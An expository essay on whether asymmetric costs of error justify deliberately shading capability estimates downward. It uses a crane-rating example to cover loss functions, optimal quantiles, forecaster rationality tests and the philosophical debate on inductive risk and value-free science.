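# Whether unequal costs of error justify deliberately low estimates of capability

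## Estimates, bias and the unequal costs of being wrong

A capability is what a structure, person, method or system can do under stated conditions, such as the load a crane can lift on level ground or the distance a swimmer can cover in cold water. People rarely know a capability exactly, so they estimate it, and other people then act on the estimate. In many cases, an error in one direction is far worse than an error in the other. If an engineer rates a crane too high, it may tip over with a load on the hook, whereas a rating that is too low makes the site hire a bigger crane than it needs. People therefore often lower the figure on purpose. Moving an estimate toward the side where error does less harm is called shading, and the result is a conservative estimate. Shading reduces the risk of the worse error, but whoever reads the low figure learns less about the crane. Statisticians, philosophers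 of science, psychologists and engineers have argued over when shading is justified, and people who test AI systems now have to decide whether to do it too.

### A crane of uncertain capacity

The "stated conditions" can be detailed. US workplace rules count a crane on rails as tipping when half of the wheels farthest from the load leave the rail, according to eCFR's *Crawler locomotive and truck cranes*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations. The rules also specify that the track is level to within 1 percent, the boom is in its least stable direction and the load is hanging still. With a steeper track or a swinging load, the crane's capability would be different.

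Suppose an engineer has to estimate how much a particular crane can lift before it tips. Her tests and calculations leave some doubt, which she describes with a normal probability distribution (a symmetric bell curve) with a mean of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1 tonne. She therefore thinks there is about a 68 percent chance that the true capacity is between 9 and 11 tonnes, and about an 84 percent chance that it is above 9.

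The site manager wants a single number for an uncertain quantity, which is called a point estimate. The natural one here is 10 tonnes. It is also the best estimate, meaning one that sits at the centre of the evidence and has not been deliberately raised or lowered. The centre can be the mean (the average, weighted by probability), the median (the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of) or the mode (the most probable value). All three coincide on a bell curve, so the choice between them doesn't matter for the crane, but they can differ widely on a lopsided distribution.

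### Bias and calibration

Bias is a property of the method that produces an estimate, and it shows up only over many uses. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a systematic tendency of an estimate to deviate from the true value. A method is mean-unbiased if the expected value of its estimates equals the true value, and median-unbiased if it overestimates exactly as often as it underestimates. A test that overrates cranes by 3 tonnes one time in four and underrates them by 1 tonne the other three times would be mean-unbiased, because its errors average zero, but it would give too low a figure for three cranes out of four.

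An estimate can be biased without anyone intending it. Robertson and colleagues discuss clinical trials that researchers may stop halfway if the treatment already looks good enough. Estimates of the effect tend to be too high in trials that stop early, partly because good results that arise by chance help trigger the stop, and too low in trials that continue. When someone shades an estimate, by contrast, they choose the direction of the bias.

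Probabilities need a separate check for calibration, which is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, rain falls on about 20 percent of the days given a 20 percent chance of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States. Same-day forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a same-day chance of 20 percent, rain fell only 5.5 percent of the time.

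Bickel and Kim suggest that this gap came from how the channel produced its forecasts. Its forecasters edited a description of the weather ("partly cloudy", "isolated thunder"), and software then adjusted the underlying probabilities, apparently treating all chances below 30 percent as nearly equivalent. Viewers presumably mind a soaking more than an unneeded umbrella, which could be a motive for caution, but a lopsided record is weak evidence that anyone deliberately biased the forecasts. Good calibration is also limited evidence that forecasts are useful. A forecaster who repeated the long-run frequency of rain every morning would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

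### What an error costs

A loss function gives the cost of each possible error according to its size and direction. The expected loss of a choice is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, which *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) applies to single-number forecasts, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

The best estimate then depends on the loss function, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. If loss grows with the square of the error, the mean is best; if it grows in proportion to the error, the median is. Sher (2013), in *Appropriate and Inappropriate Estimation Techniques*, proved that among loss functions that depend only on distance from the truth, squared distance is the only one for which the mean is always best, and plain distance is the only one for which the median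 is. The mode is best only when every wrong answer is equally bad.

Gneiting ran a simulation in which the best forecaster depended on how errors were scored. Three imaginary forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician who knew the process that generated the prices always gave the true mean, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. On squared error the statistician won easily. On absolute error the pessimist came out slightly ahead of the statistician, with an average of 0.96 against 0.97, because most prices fell well below the mean and the median was less than half of it. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist won. A low estimate can therefore score well merely because of the scoring method, even when the forecaster knows nothing about the market and high forecasts carry no danger.

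Overrating the crane is dangerous, so the loss function is asymmetric, with a greater loss for overrating the crane than for underrating it by the same amount. Suppose each tonne of overrating adds 9 units of loss and each tonne of underrating adds 1. If the engineer reports 10 tonnes and the true capacity is 9, the loss is 9 units; if the true capacity is 11, the loss is 1. Averaged over her distribution for the true capacity, the loss from reporting 10 tonnes is about 4 units, and nine tenths of that comes from the chance that the crane is weaker than reported. A somewhat lower report would reduce the average loss, but it would no longer describe the centre of her evidence.

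### When to act

Many decisions need no point estimate. The crane operator, for example, must either lift a load or refuse. Let p be the probability that lifting is right, A the cost of lifting wrongly, and B the cost of refusing wrongly.

- Lifting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A.
- Refusing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pB.
- Lifting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pB, which rearranges to p > A/(A + B).

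The action threshold, A/(A + B), is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it the same way for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. They also show that only the difference in cost between the wrong choice and the right one matters in each state of the world, so A and B are the extra costs of choosing wrongly.

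Suppose a tipped crane costs a fixed 9 units and a needless refusal a fixed 1, instead of the per-tonne costs used earlier. The threshold for lifting is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. For a 9-tonne load, the engineer's distribution gives a probability of 0.84 that the crane can manage. Lifting has an expected cost of about 1.4 units and refusing about 0.8, so the operator refuses. For an 8.5-tonne load the probability is 0.93, and he lifts. If the two mistakes had cost the same, the threshold would have been 0.5 and he would have lifted both loads. The probabilities would still have been 0.84 and 0.93, because the costs affect only the threshold.

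Unequal costs can equally lower the threshold for acting. In medicine, the formula for this threshold goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This equals H/(H + B), the same formula as the crane operator's. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 0.1, and most patients near that threshold will not have the disease.

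*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. It loses the full amount on a fraud it approves and earns 2 percent on an honest payment. For a $1,000 purchase, a wrong refusal costs the bank $40 (the $20 loss plus the $20 it would have earned), and a wrong approval costs $1,020 (the $1,000 loss plus the $20 it would have gained by refusing). The bank should therefore refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 40/1,060, or about 4 percent. For a $10 purchase, the threshold is about 40 percent.

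The simple formula assumes that the choice is final, but a doctor can often order a test first. For cases where testing is an option, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test between them. The formula also assumes that the costs do not depend on p. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors break this assumption when they define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The clot is then counted twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

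### Four ways to err on the safe side

People use "erring on the safe side" for at least four different things, and the crane can illustrate each.

The engineer might sincerely come to believe the crane is weaker than her evidence indicates, and put the mean at 8.5 tonnes. This is a distorted belief. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) defines the interesting sense of cognitive bias roughly as beliefs that depart systematically from those a person would hold after weighing the evidence correctly.

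Or she might give a shaded report, in which she believes the capacity is 10 tonnes but writes 8.5 in the box marked "estimated capacity". Her judgement is unchanged, but the reader does not see it and may not suspect that the reported figure differs from it. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on how easily this happens when people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters give means, some give medians, and some who face asymmetric losses give a figure from further out in the distribution.

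A third course is to follow a cautious decision rule: believe 10 tonnes, report 10 tonnes with the standard deviation, and lift only when the probability of success exceeds 0.9. McKay and Efferson give the example of a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from grain. An operator who minds losing wheat more than keeping chaff turns the blower down. The machine then makes more errors in total, but less serious ones, and the operator doesn't need a false belief about the wheat to get this result.

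Finally, a physical safety margin is a real gap between the load a crane can bear and the load it is given. A heavier counterweight or a lighter load widens the gap. The US rules in eCFR create one by capping a crane's rated load at 75 to 85 percent of the load that would tip it, depending on the mounting, and by forbidding anyone to exceed the rating except in tests. At 85 percent, a crane that tips at 10 tonnes is rated at 8.5 tonnes. The shaded report gives the same figure, but with the rating, anyone who knows the percentage can calculate the tipping load.

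The four are hard to tell apart from decisions alone. Take two operators who both refuse the 9-tonne load. One accepts the engineer's distribution but requires a 0.9 probability of success. The other would accept anything better than even odds but believes the mean capacity is 8.5 tonnes, which puts the chance of a successful lift at about 0.31. Ling and Sheng make the same point about classifiers, where doubling the prior probability of a class has the same effect on the choice as doubling the cost of missing it. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour alone reveals very little about belief. The difference between the two operators shows only when someone asks them for a probability or when the costs change.

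### Relied-on and feared capabilities

The crane's strength is a relied-on capability, meaning that its absence causes harm, so overrating it is the dangerous error. Underrating is the dangerous error for a feared capability, which does harm by being present.

A child-resistant medicine bottle involves both an ability people rely on, an adult's ability to open it, and one they fear, a small child's ability to do the same. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sets a test for both, summarised in its *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. At least 85 percent of the children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten. At least 90 percent of the adults must succeed within five minutes.

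A manufacturer that underestimates adults' grip will make a pill bottle's cap easier to turn, which is the safe error for the adults. But if it underestimates a three-year-old's grip, the child could open the bottle. The conservative estimate of a feared capability is therefore a high one. A low estimate can be the cautious choice only where someone relies on the capability, and even then only under certain conditions.

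In both cases, unequal costs give people a reason to be careful. The operator's calculation shows that these costs can change the threshold without changing the probability. Whether they can also justify the other three forms of caution (a shaded report, a distorted belief or a physical margin) requires further argument.

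## Why the least costly single number can be a biased one

The best formal argument for a shaded report is that the site manager will act on a single number. If the engineer knows how much loss each kind of error causes, she can look for the number with the lowest expected loss.

### The best figure when costs are linear

Overrating the crane costs k_o = 9 units per tonne, as before, and underrating it costs k_u = 1 unit per tonne. The engineer is deciding whether to report r tonnes or slightly more. F(r) is the probability that the true capacity is below r.

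- If the true capacity is above r, a higher figure reduces an underestimate and saves k_u per tonne. The probability of this is 1 − F(r).
- If the true capacity is below r, a higher figure makes an overestimate worse and costs k_o per tonne. The probability of this is F(r).

Raising the figure reduces expected loss as long as k_u(1 − F(r)) is greater than k_o F(r). The best report makes the two equal, so F(r) = k_u/(k_u + k_o).

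The best single number is therefore a quantile, a value with a given share of the probability below it. For the crane, the share is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the engineer should report the 10th percentile, which is 8.72 tonnes on her bell curve.

*Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the same quantile and gives formulas for the expected loss on a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reporting the mean gives an expected loss of (k_u + k_o)σ/√(2π), which is 3.99 units for the crane. Reporting the best quantile gives an expected loss of (k_u + k_o)σφ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that quantile, here about 0.176. This comes to 1.76 units, less than half the loss from reporting the mean. In exchange, the engineer accepts a figure that will be too low for nine cranes in ten, and too low by 1.28 tonnes on average.

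The two costs affect the best figure only through their ratio. The table gives that figure for several ratios, first for the engineer's present uncertainty and then for a crane she has tested more thoroughly.

| Cost per tonne of overrating, relative to underrating | Best percentile | Best figure, standard deviation 1 tonne | Best figure, standard deviation 0.25 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 10.00 | 10.00 |
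| 1.5 times | 40th | 9.75 | 9.94 |
| 3 times | 25th | 9.33 | 9.83 |
| 9 times | 10th | 8.72 | 9.68 |
| 99 times | 1st | 7.67 | 9.42 |

With better knowledge, the least costly estimate is closer to the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.25 tonnes and the costs are still nine to one, the engineer should subtract only 0.32 tonnes from the mean, instead of 1.28. A tipping crane is just as dangerous as before, but the subtraction is smaller because large overestimates are much less likely.

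The formula also works for feared capabilities. If the loss from underrating were nine times the loss from overrating, the best figure would be the 90th percentile, or 11.28 tonnes. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that the method works for any distribution, not just a bell curve, because one can plot the cumulative probability and read off the value where it reaches k_u/(k_u + k_o). Structural engineers also use low percentiles as strength values, though they don't usually derive them from an explicit ratio of losses.

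The figure of 8.72 tonnes is also the heaviest load that the crane has a 0.9 chance of lifting, and 0.9 was the operator's action threshold. An operator who lifts anything up to the reported figure will therefore make the same choices as one who sees the whole distribution and applies the threshold. This is one reason critics say that such a number is really a decision.

### When large errors are disproportionately bad

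Linear costs treat the third tonne of overrating as no worse than the first, which is doubtful for a crane. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used a loss function that the economist Hal Varian had introduced in work on real estate assessment. It is called LINEX, because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

L(D) = b(e^(aD) − aD − 1)

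D is the estimate minus the truth, b is a positive number that sets the scale, and a sets the direction and degree of asymmetry. When a is positive, an overestimate produces a larger loss than an underestimate of the same size. With a = 2 and b = 1, overrating the crane by 1 tonne produces a loss of 4.4 units, and overrating it by 2 tonnes produces a loss of 49.6. Underrating it by the same amounts produces losses of 1.1 and 3.0.

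To find the best report r, write x for the true capacity and E for an average over the engineer's distribution. The expected loss is

b(e^(ar) E[e^(−ax)] − a(r − E[x]) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to r to zero gives e^(ar) E[e^(−ax)] = 1, so r = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−ax)]. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, E[e^(−ax)] equals e^(−aμ + a²v/2), and the solution simplifies to

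r = μ − av/2.

With a = 2, the best figure is 9 tonnes when the standard deviation is 1 tonne (variance 1) and 9.94 tonnes when it is 0.25 tonnes (variance 0.0625). Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter cuts the shading to a sixteenth, whereas under linear costs it cut the shading only to a quarter. LINEX shading mostly protects against large overestimates, which become rare very quickly as the distribution narrows.

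The benefit of shading also shrinks. For the poorly tested crane, moving from the mean to the figure that minimizes expected loss reduces that loss from 6.4 units to 2.0. For the well-tested crane, the loss falls only from 0.133 to 0.125, which would hardly justify having to explain to the site manager why the figure isn't the engineer's best estimate.

Zellner's own example was a regression, in which a forecaster fits a line to past data and uses it to predict a new value. The usual least-squares forecast is unbiased, but under LINEX loss the shaded forecast has a lower expected loss, whatever the line's true coefficients are.

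### Why a fixed allowance is a poor substitute

An earlier paper, Granger's *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), argued that costs in economics and management are often asymmetric and suggested the simpler method of adding a constant to the ordinary forecast. Granger called this method useful but suboptimal. According to Christoffersen and Diebold, Granger had shown that it is optimal when the process is normally distributed, its uncertainty never changes, and the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error.

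The variance of many quantities changes over time. Asset prices, for instance, go through calm and turbulent periods. Christoffersen and Diebold proved that when the forecast distribution is normal but its variance changes, the best forecast is the mean plus an adjustment that changes with the variance. For other distributions, the adjustment can also depend on other features of their shape, such as skew. The right amount of bias therefore varies over time even if the costs of error stay the same.

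They also compared three forecasters: one who adjusts to current uncertainty, one who always applies the adjustment that suits average conditions, and one who reports the plain mean. The first always does best. The fixed adjustment can be much better than none in turbulent periods, but it is worse than none in very calm ones.

The same thing can happen with cranes if the engineer gets used to subtracting 1.28 tonnes and does so even for the well-tested crane. Under the linear costs, her expected loss is then 1.28 units, compared with 1.00 for reporting the mean and 0.44 for reporting 9.68 tonnes. Under the LINEX costs, habitually subtracting 1 tonne gives an expected loss of 1.15 units, almost nine times the loss from not shading at all. The formal case for shading therefore supports a margin tied to the current uncertainty, but gives little support to a customary deduction that stays in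 place after better tests come in.

### Irrational forecasters or cautious ones?

If biased numbers can be optimal, an outsider can infer less from a record of bias than it might seem. Economists ran into this problem when they tested whether professional forecasters were rational, meaning that they used their information efficiently. The standard test regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. Many forecasters failed, but the test assumes squared-error loss, under which a rational forecaster reports the mean.

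Zellner raised the problem when discussing a study by Victor Zarnowitz, in which almost all of the forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated growth. He suggested three possible explanations, which were that the period was unusual, that the forecasters were irrational, or that they were deliberately shifting their forecasts because errors in one direction were worse for them. He wrote that past errors alone could not show which explanation was right.

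He did show how to calculate the asymmetry if we assume the third explanation and LINEX loss. The estimate of a is −2 times the average error, divided by the average forecast variance. An engineer whose reports average 1 tonne too low, with a forecast variance of 1, would get a = 2. But the formula gives a value for any record of bias, even if the engineer's reports were low because she misread her instruments.

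In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) tried to separate the explanations with data from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They studied 108 people who had each made at least 20 forecasts of the growth of US output in current prices between 1968 and 2004. Ninety of them had underpredicted growth on average.

Their method estimates from the data how unequal the costs are. The parameter α is the weight on underpredictions, and 1 − α is the weight on overpredictions. Equal costs give α = 0.5, and the crane's nine-to-one costs would give α = 0.1. For this survey they applied the weights to squared errors, so ordinary squared-error loss was a special case.

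When α is free to vary, a forecaster can hardly fail the test just for being biased on average. The test relies instead on information the forecaster already had, such as their previous error or the latest change in output. Whatever this information shows, a rational forecaster with unequal costs should lean the same way, to the degree those costs imply. If one value of α fits the errors after a good quarter and a quite different value fits them after a bad one, unequal costs of this form can't explain the errors.

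Elliott and colleagues ran seven versions of the test, each using different information. When they assumed equal costs, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5 percent level, depending on the version. When they let α vary, between 3 and 14 failed. About five would fail by chance if all were rational. Most of the estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, a mild asymmetry, an overprediction counts 1.5 times as much as an underprediction of the same size. With linear costs, the same ratio would lower the crane's figure only from 10 tonnes to 9.75.

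These results show that unequal costs could explain most of the failures. They are weaker evidence that the forecasters really had such costs, because tests on records this short often miss inefficient forecasting, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also looked at a second survey that recorded where each forecaster worked. The 6 academics had estimates of α closer to 0.5 than the 12 forecasters in industry or the 15 in banking. At the 10 percent level, the test with equal costs rejected six bankers, one industry forecaster and no academics. Academics presumably lose least from an error in either direction, so this is the pattern we would expect if costs were unequal, but six academics is a very small sample.

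Later estimates are mixed. Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, applied a refined version of the method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their estimates were close to 0.5 for real output and prices, but clearly asymmetric for consumption and investment, where overprediction was the costlier error. They also warn that the estimates are very sensitive to which information the analyst includes. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, estimated that the US Federal Reserve treats overpredicting economic growth as about 1.5 times as costly as underpredicting it. For a manufacturer of personal computers, they found underprediction to be about four times as costly as overprediction, which makes sense for a firm that would rather hold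 extra stock than lose customers.

### Can unequal costs excuse any bias?

Forecasts of government budgets show how easily this reasoning can become circular. An earlier paper, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), studied 20 years of International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the IMF's current-year forecasts overpredicted the deficit in 15 or 17 of the 20 years. The estimates of α for these countries were mostly 0.25 or lower, which would make underpredicting a deficit at least three times as costly as overpredicting it.

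With linear costs and no additional information in the test, the estimate of α is the share of years in which the forecast was too low. If 15 of 20 forecasts were too high, α is 5/20, or 0.25. In that case the "cost ratio" only restates the bias, so it can't explain it.

The tests that add further information are less open to this complaint, and some forecasts failed them. Once α was free to vary, Elliott and colleagues could no longer reject the rationality of any of the current-year forecasts at the 5 percent level, but they still found evidence against the rationality of the IMF's year-ahead forecasts for the United Kingdom, the United States and France.

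When the analyst can choose any loss function, very different choices can lead to exactly the same forecasts, as Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) show in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*. The linear rule measures an error by the distance between the estimate and the truth. One can instead rescale both before measuring the distance, for example by cubing them. Raising the estimate slightly increases the loss if the estimate is already too high and reduces it if the estimate is too low. Rescaling changes both effects by the same factor, so the best quantile stays the same.

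Suppose the true value is 1. If the loss is half the difference between the cubes of the estimate and the true value, an estimate of 2 gives a loss of 3.5 and an estimate of 0 gives a loss of 0.5, so overestimating is seven times as bad. If the loss is half the difference between their square roots, the losses are about 0.2 and 0.5, so underestimating is more than twice as bad. Reporting the median minimizes the expected loss in both cases. Someone who sees only the forecasts can therefore work out which quantile the forecaster reports, but not which error is worse for the forecaster.

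Lieli and colleagues illustrated this with the IMF's deficit forecasts for France from 1980 to 2000. They tried five scales, including the ordinary one, and got estimates of α from 0.33 to 0.46. None differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5 percent level, but the corresponding loss functions were lopsided in different directions. They concluded that analysts who infer costs from α need to use knowledge of the subject to justify assuming that loss depends only on the size and direction of the error.

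This objection doesn't affect the derivation of the quantile, because the engineer calculates a report from the costs, and that calculation is sound if the costs are right. The objection applies to economists who try to infer the costs from reports, since many different costs fit the same reports. Patton and Timmermann partly address this problem with tests of rationality that don't require a known loss function but do require assumptions about how the quantity being forecast behaves.

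Bias can also be optimal when the costs of error are equal, if the forecast affects the outcome. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) considers central bank staff who predict inflation for the officials who set interest rates. A forecast of high inflation prompts a rise in rates, which lowers inflation by an amount the staff can't fully predict. A stronger response makes the outcome more uncertain. Staff who want the smallest squared error should therefore make the forecast respond less to their information, accepting some bias in return for less variance.

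Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts of inflation were biased for long periods, and that the direction of the bias changed over time. If unequal costs were the whole explanation, the Fed's view of which error was worse must have reversed too. It could have, since priorities change, but we can't tell from the forecasts alone. The crane example avoids this complication because the crane's strength doesn't depend on the engineer's report.

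Guler and colleagues quote a standard of proof from the economists Michael Keane and David Runkle, which is that biased forecasters could still count as rational if someone showed that their costs of overestimating and underestimating really differed. Elliott and colleagues also call for data on what forecast errors actually cost. An engineer can meet this standard by writing down her costs before she sees the test results. Others can then also check whether her deductions match those costs. With linear costs of nine to one, she should subtract 1.28 tonnes for the poorly tested crane and 0.32 for the well-tested one. If she subtracts 1.28 tonnes from both, her stated costs don't explain her figures.

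## Whether caution belongs in the estimate or in the decision

Suppose an engineer rating a crane has written down how serious each kind of error would be. She can lower the capacity figure to allow for this, or she can report what the tests show and leave the site manager to allow for it when he decides what to lift. If the two agree on how serious the errors would be and nobody else sees the figure, the crane lifts the same loads either way. The choice matters when other people use the figure, or when someone acting on it doesn't know how the engineer arrived at it.

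### The separation argument

The argument for keeping costs out of estimates runs as follows:

1. The evidence settles how probable each possible capacity is.
2. The cost of an error depends on what someone does with the crane, so the costs belong to whoever decides.
3. Different people use the same estimate for different decisions, and their costs differ.
4. The estimator should therefore report the whole distribution and leave the costs out.

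On this view, 8.72 tonnes is a good load rating for a site where overrating is nine times as bad as underrating, but an engineer who records it as the "estimated capacity" is presenting a choice of rating as an estimate.

Suppose three sites hire the same crane. At the first, overrating and underrating the crane cause equal losses. At the second, overrating causes nine times the loss that underrating does, and at the third, beside a railway line, 99 times. The table gives each site's expected loss if it acts on the best figure for equal losses (10.00 tonnes), for nine-to-one losses (8.72 tonnes) or for 99-to-one losses (7.67 tonnes). The unit is the loss from underrating the crane by one tonne.

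| Cost of overrating, relative to underrating | Acts on 10.00 | Acts on 8.72 | Acts on 7.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 times | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 99 times | 39.9 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

No single figure suits all three sites. The most cautious one nearly triples the loss at the site with equal costs, and the middle one more than doubles the loss at the site beside the railway. If the engineer sends the distribution instead, each site can work out its own figure. The table also shows why people shade their estimates down. A railway site that used the engineer's 10 tonnes without adjustment would do far worse than any site that used a figure that was too low.

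All three sites rely on the crane. Suppose the curator of a museum next door wants to know whether thieves could use it to lift a 9-tonne bronze from the museum's courtyard. For her, the crane's strength is a feared capability. If she mistakes 8.72 tonnes for the engineer's estimate, she will conclude that the bronze is too heavy to steal, even though the engineer thinks there is an 84 percent chance that the crane can lift it.

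### Counting the same caution twice

Shading can also go wrong when everyone has the same costs. Say an analyst applies the nine-to-one ratio and reports 8.72 tonnes as a best estimate. The manager knows that the standard deviation after testing is 1 tonne. He takes 8.72 for the mean, applies the same ratio and subtracts another 1.28 tonnes. The result, 7.44 tonnes, is about the 0.5th percentile of the analyst's real distribution, and the expected loss rises from 1.76 units to 2.58.

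Neither of them made an arithmetic mistake, but together they act as if overrating the crane were about 190 times as bad as underrating it, which neither believes. The manager will now refuse an 8-tonne load that the crane has a 98 percent chance of lifting. With a fixed cost of 9 for a tipped crane and 1 for a needless refusal, refusing that load has almost five times the expected cost of lifting it.

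In this example, too much caution is still better than none, since acting on 10 tonnes would give an expected loss of 3.99. But if a third person makes the same deduction, the figure falls to 6.16 tonnes and the expected loss rises to 3.84, which removes nearly all the benefit of caution.

A manager who has learned that analysts shade their figures may correct for it, and then an honest report misleads him. If he receives an unshaded estimate of 10 tonnes, adds 1.28 for the shading he expects and subtracts 1.28 for his own costs, he acts on 10 tonnes with no margin.

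### Does accepting a claim already involve its costs?

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave this risk to other people, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough to accept one, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner found the same judgement in the choice of significance levels. Researchers commonly used 5, 1 or 0.3 percent, and he quoted a textbook that gave custom as the only basis for these levels.

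If an engineer has to certify that a crane can lift 9 tonnes, she can't decide whether to sign from her probability of 0.84 alone, because how high it must be depends on the costs of error. This challenges the premise that only the decision-maker needs to consider those costs.

Even if Rudner is right, his argument gives the engineer a reason to withhold her signature, but not to change her estimate. She can refuse to certify the crane for 9 tonnes and still report a mean of 10. Rudner also wanted scientists to make these value judgements openly. He warned that making them unconsciously or haphazardly leaves an essential part of scientific method out of control. An engineer who lowers her estimate without saying so hides her value judgement from everyone else.

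Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Applying the stricter standard to everyone would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey thought the scientist should either give both of them the same probability or make a separate decision for each.

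Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He admitted several others, including that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes the probability of a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

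Rudner's reply is weaker if a probability just expresses the engineer's confidence. She can be 84 percent confident without holding a second belief that 0.84 is the correct number, and if she doubts her method she can widen the distribution. But she must still decide when to stop testing, and the reply does draw attention to that decision. Suppose another round of tests would cut her standard deviation from 1 tonne to 0.25. It would reduce expected loss by 1.32 units at the site with nine-to-one costs, but by only 0.60 at the site with equal costs. She can therefore properly use the costs of error to decide how much to test, even though they have no bearing on what the tests show.

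The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, called minimax, for decisions where the evidence doesn't supply probabilities. It picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, following this rule is equivalent to adopting the least favourable probabilities. This might suggest that an estimator who lacks probabilities should assume the worst, but Jeffrey objected that what counts as least favourable depends on the user's values. The site manager would have to assume that the crane is weak, while the museum would have to assume that the same crane is strong. Jeffrey allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and each assumption may be a sensible basis for action, but they can't both be estimates of the crane's strength.

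### Costs in the choice of data and models

Even a scientist who only reports probabilities has to choose data and methods first. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argued that the consequences of error should influence these earlier choices too. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, lists three of the choices she discussed:

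- which level of statistical significance to require
- how to interpret ambiguous data
- whether to assume a threshold dose below which dioxins are harmless, or to extrapolate the risk in a straight line down to the lowest doses

If researchers overstate the danger, regulators may shut down useful industries, and if they understate it, the public remains exposed.

The engineer also faces choices like this. Suppose that in one of her tests the load started to swing, which may have tipped the crane early. Her mean is 10 tonnes if she discards that test and 9.4 if she keeps it, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne either way. She has to decide how to treat the doubtful test before she can report a distribution, so the evidence alone does not settle the probabilities.

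If she finds the two treatments equally reasonable, she can give each half the weight instead of letting the danger of tipping decide between them. The combined distribution has a mean of 9.7 tonnes and a 10th percentile of 8.36. Her doubt about the test has lowered the load rating by 0.36 tonnes, and the danger of tipping has affected only her choice of percentile. If she had kept the test because tipping is dangerous and then also taken the 10th percentile, she would have arrived at 8.12 tonnes and counted that danger twice.

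Betz defends the separation of facts and values by arguing that scientists don't have to give plain answers such as "dioxins cause cancer". They can hedge by reporting a range, giving the results of several models, saying only that something is possible, or making a claim conditional on an assumption. His main example is the author guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. For example, authors who know only the order of magnitude of a quantity should report just that. Scientists therefore have more options than Jeffrey gave them, because they don't need a probability for everything.

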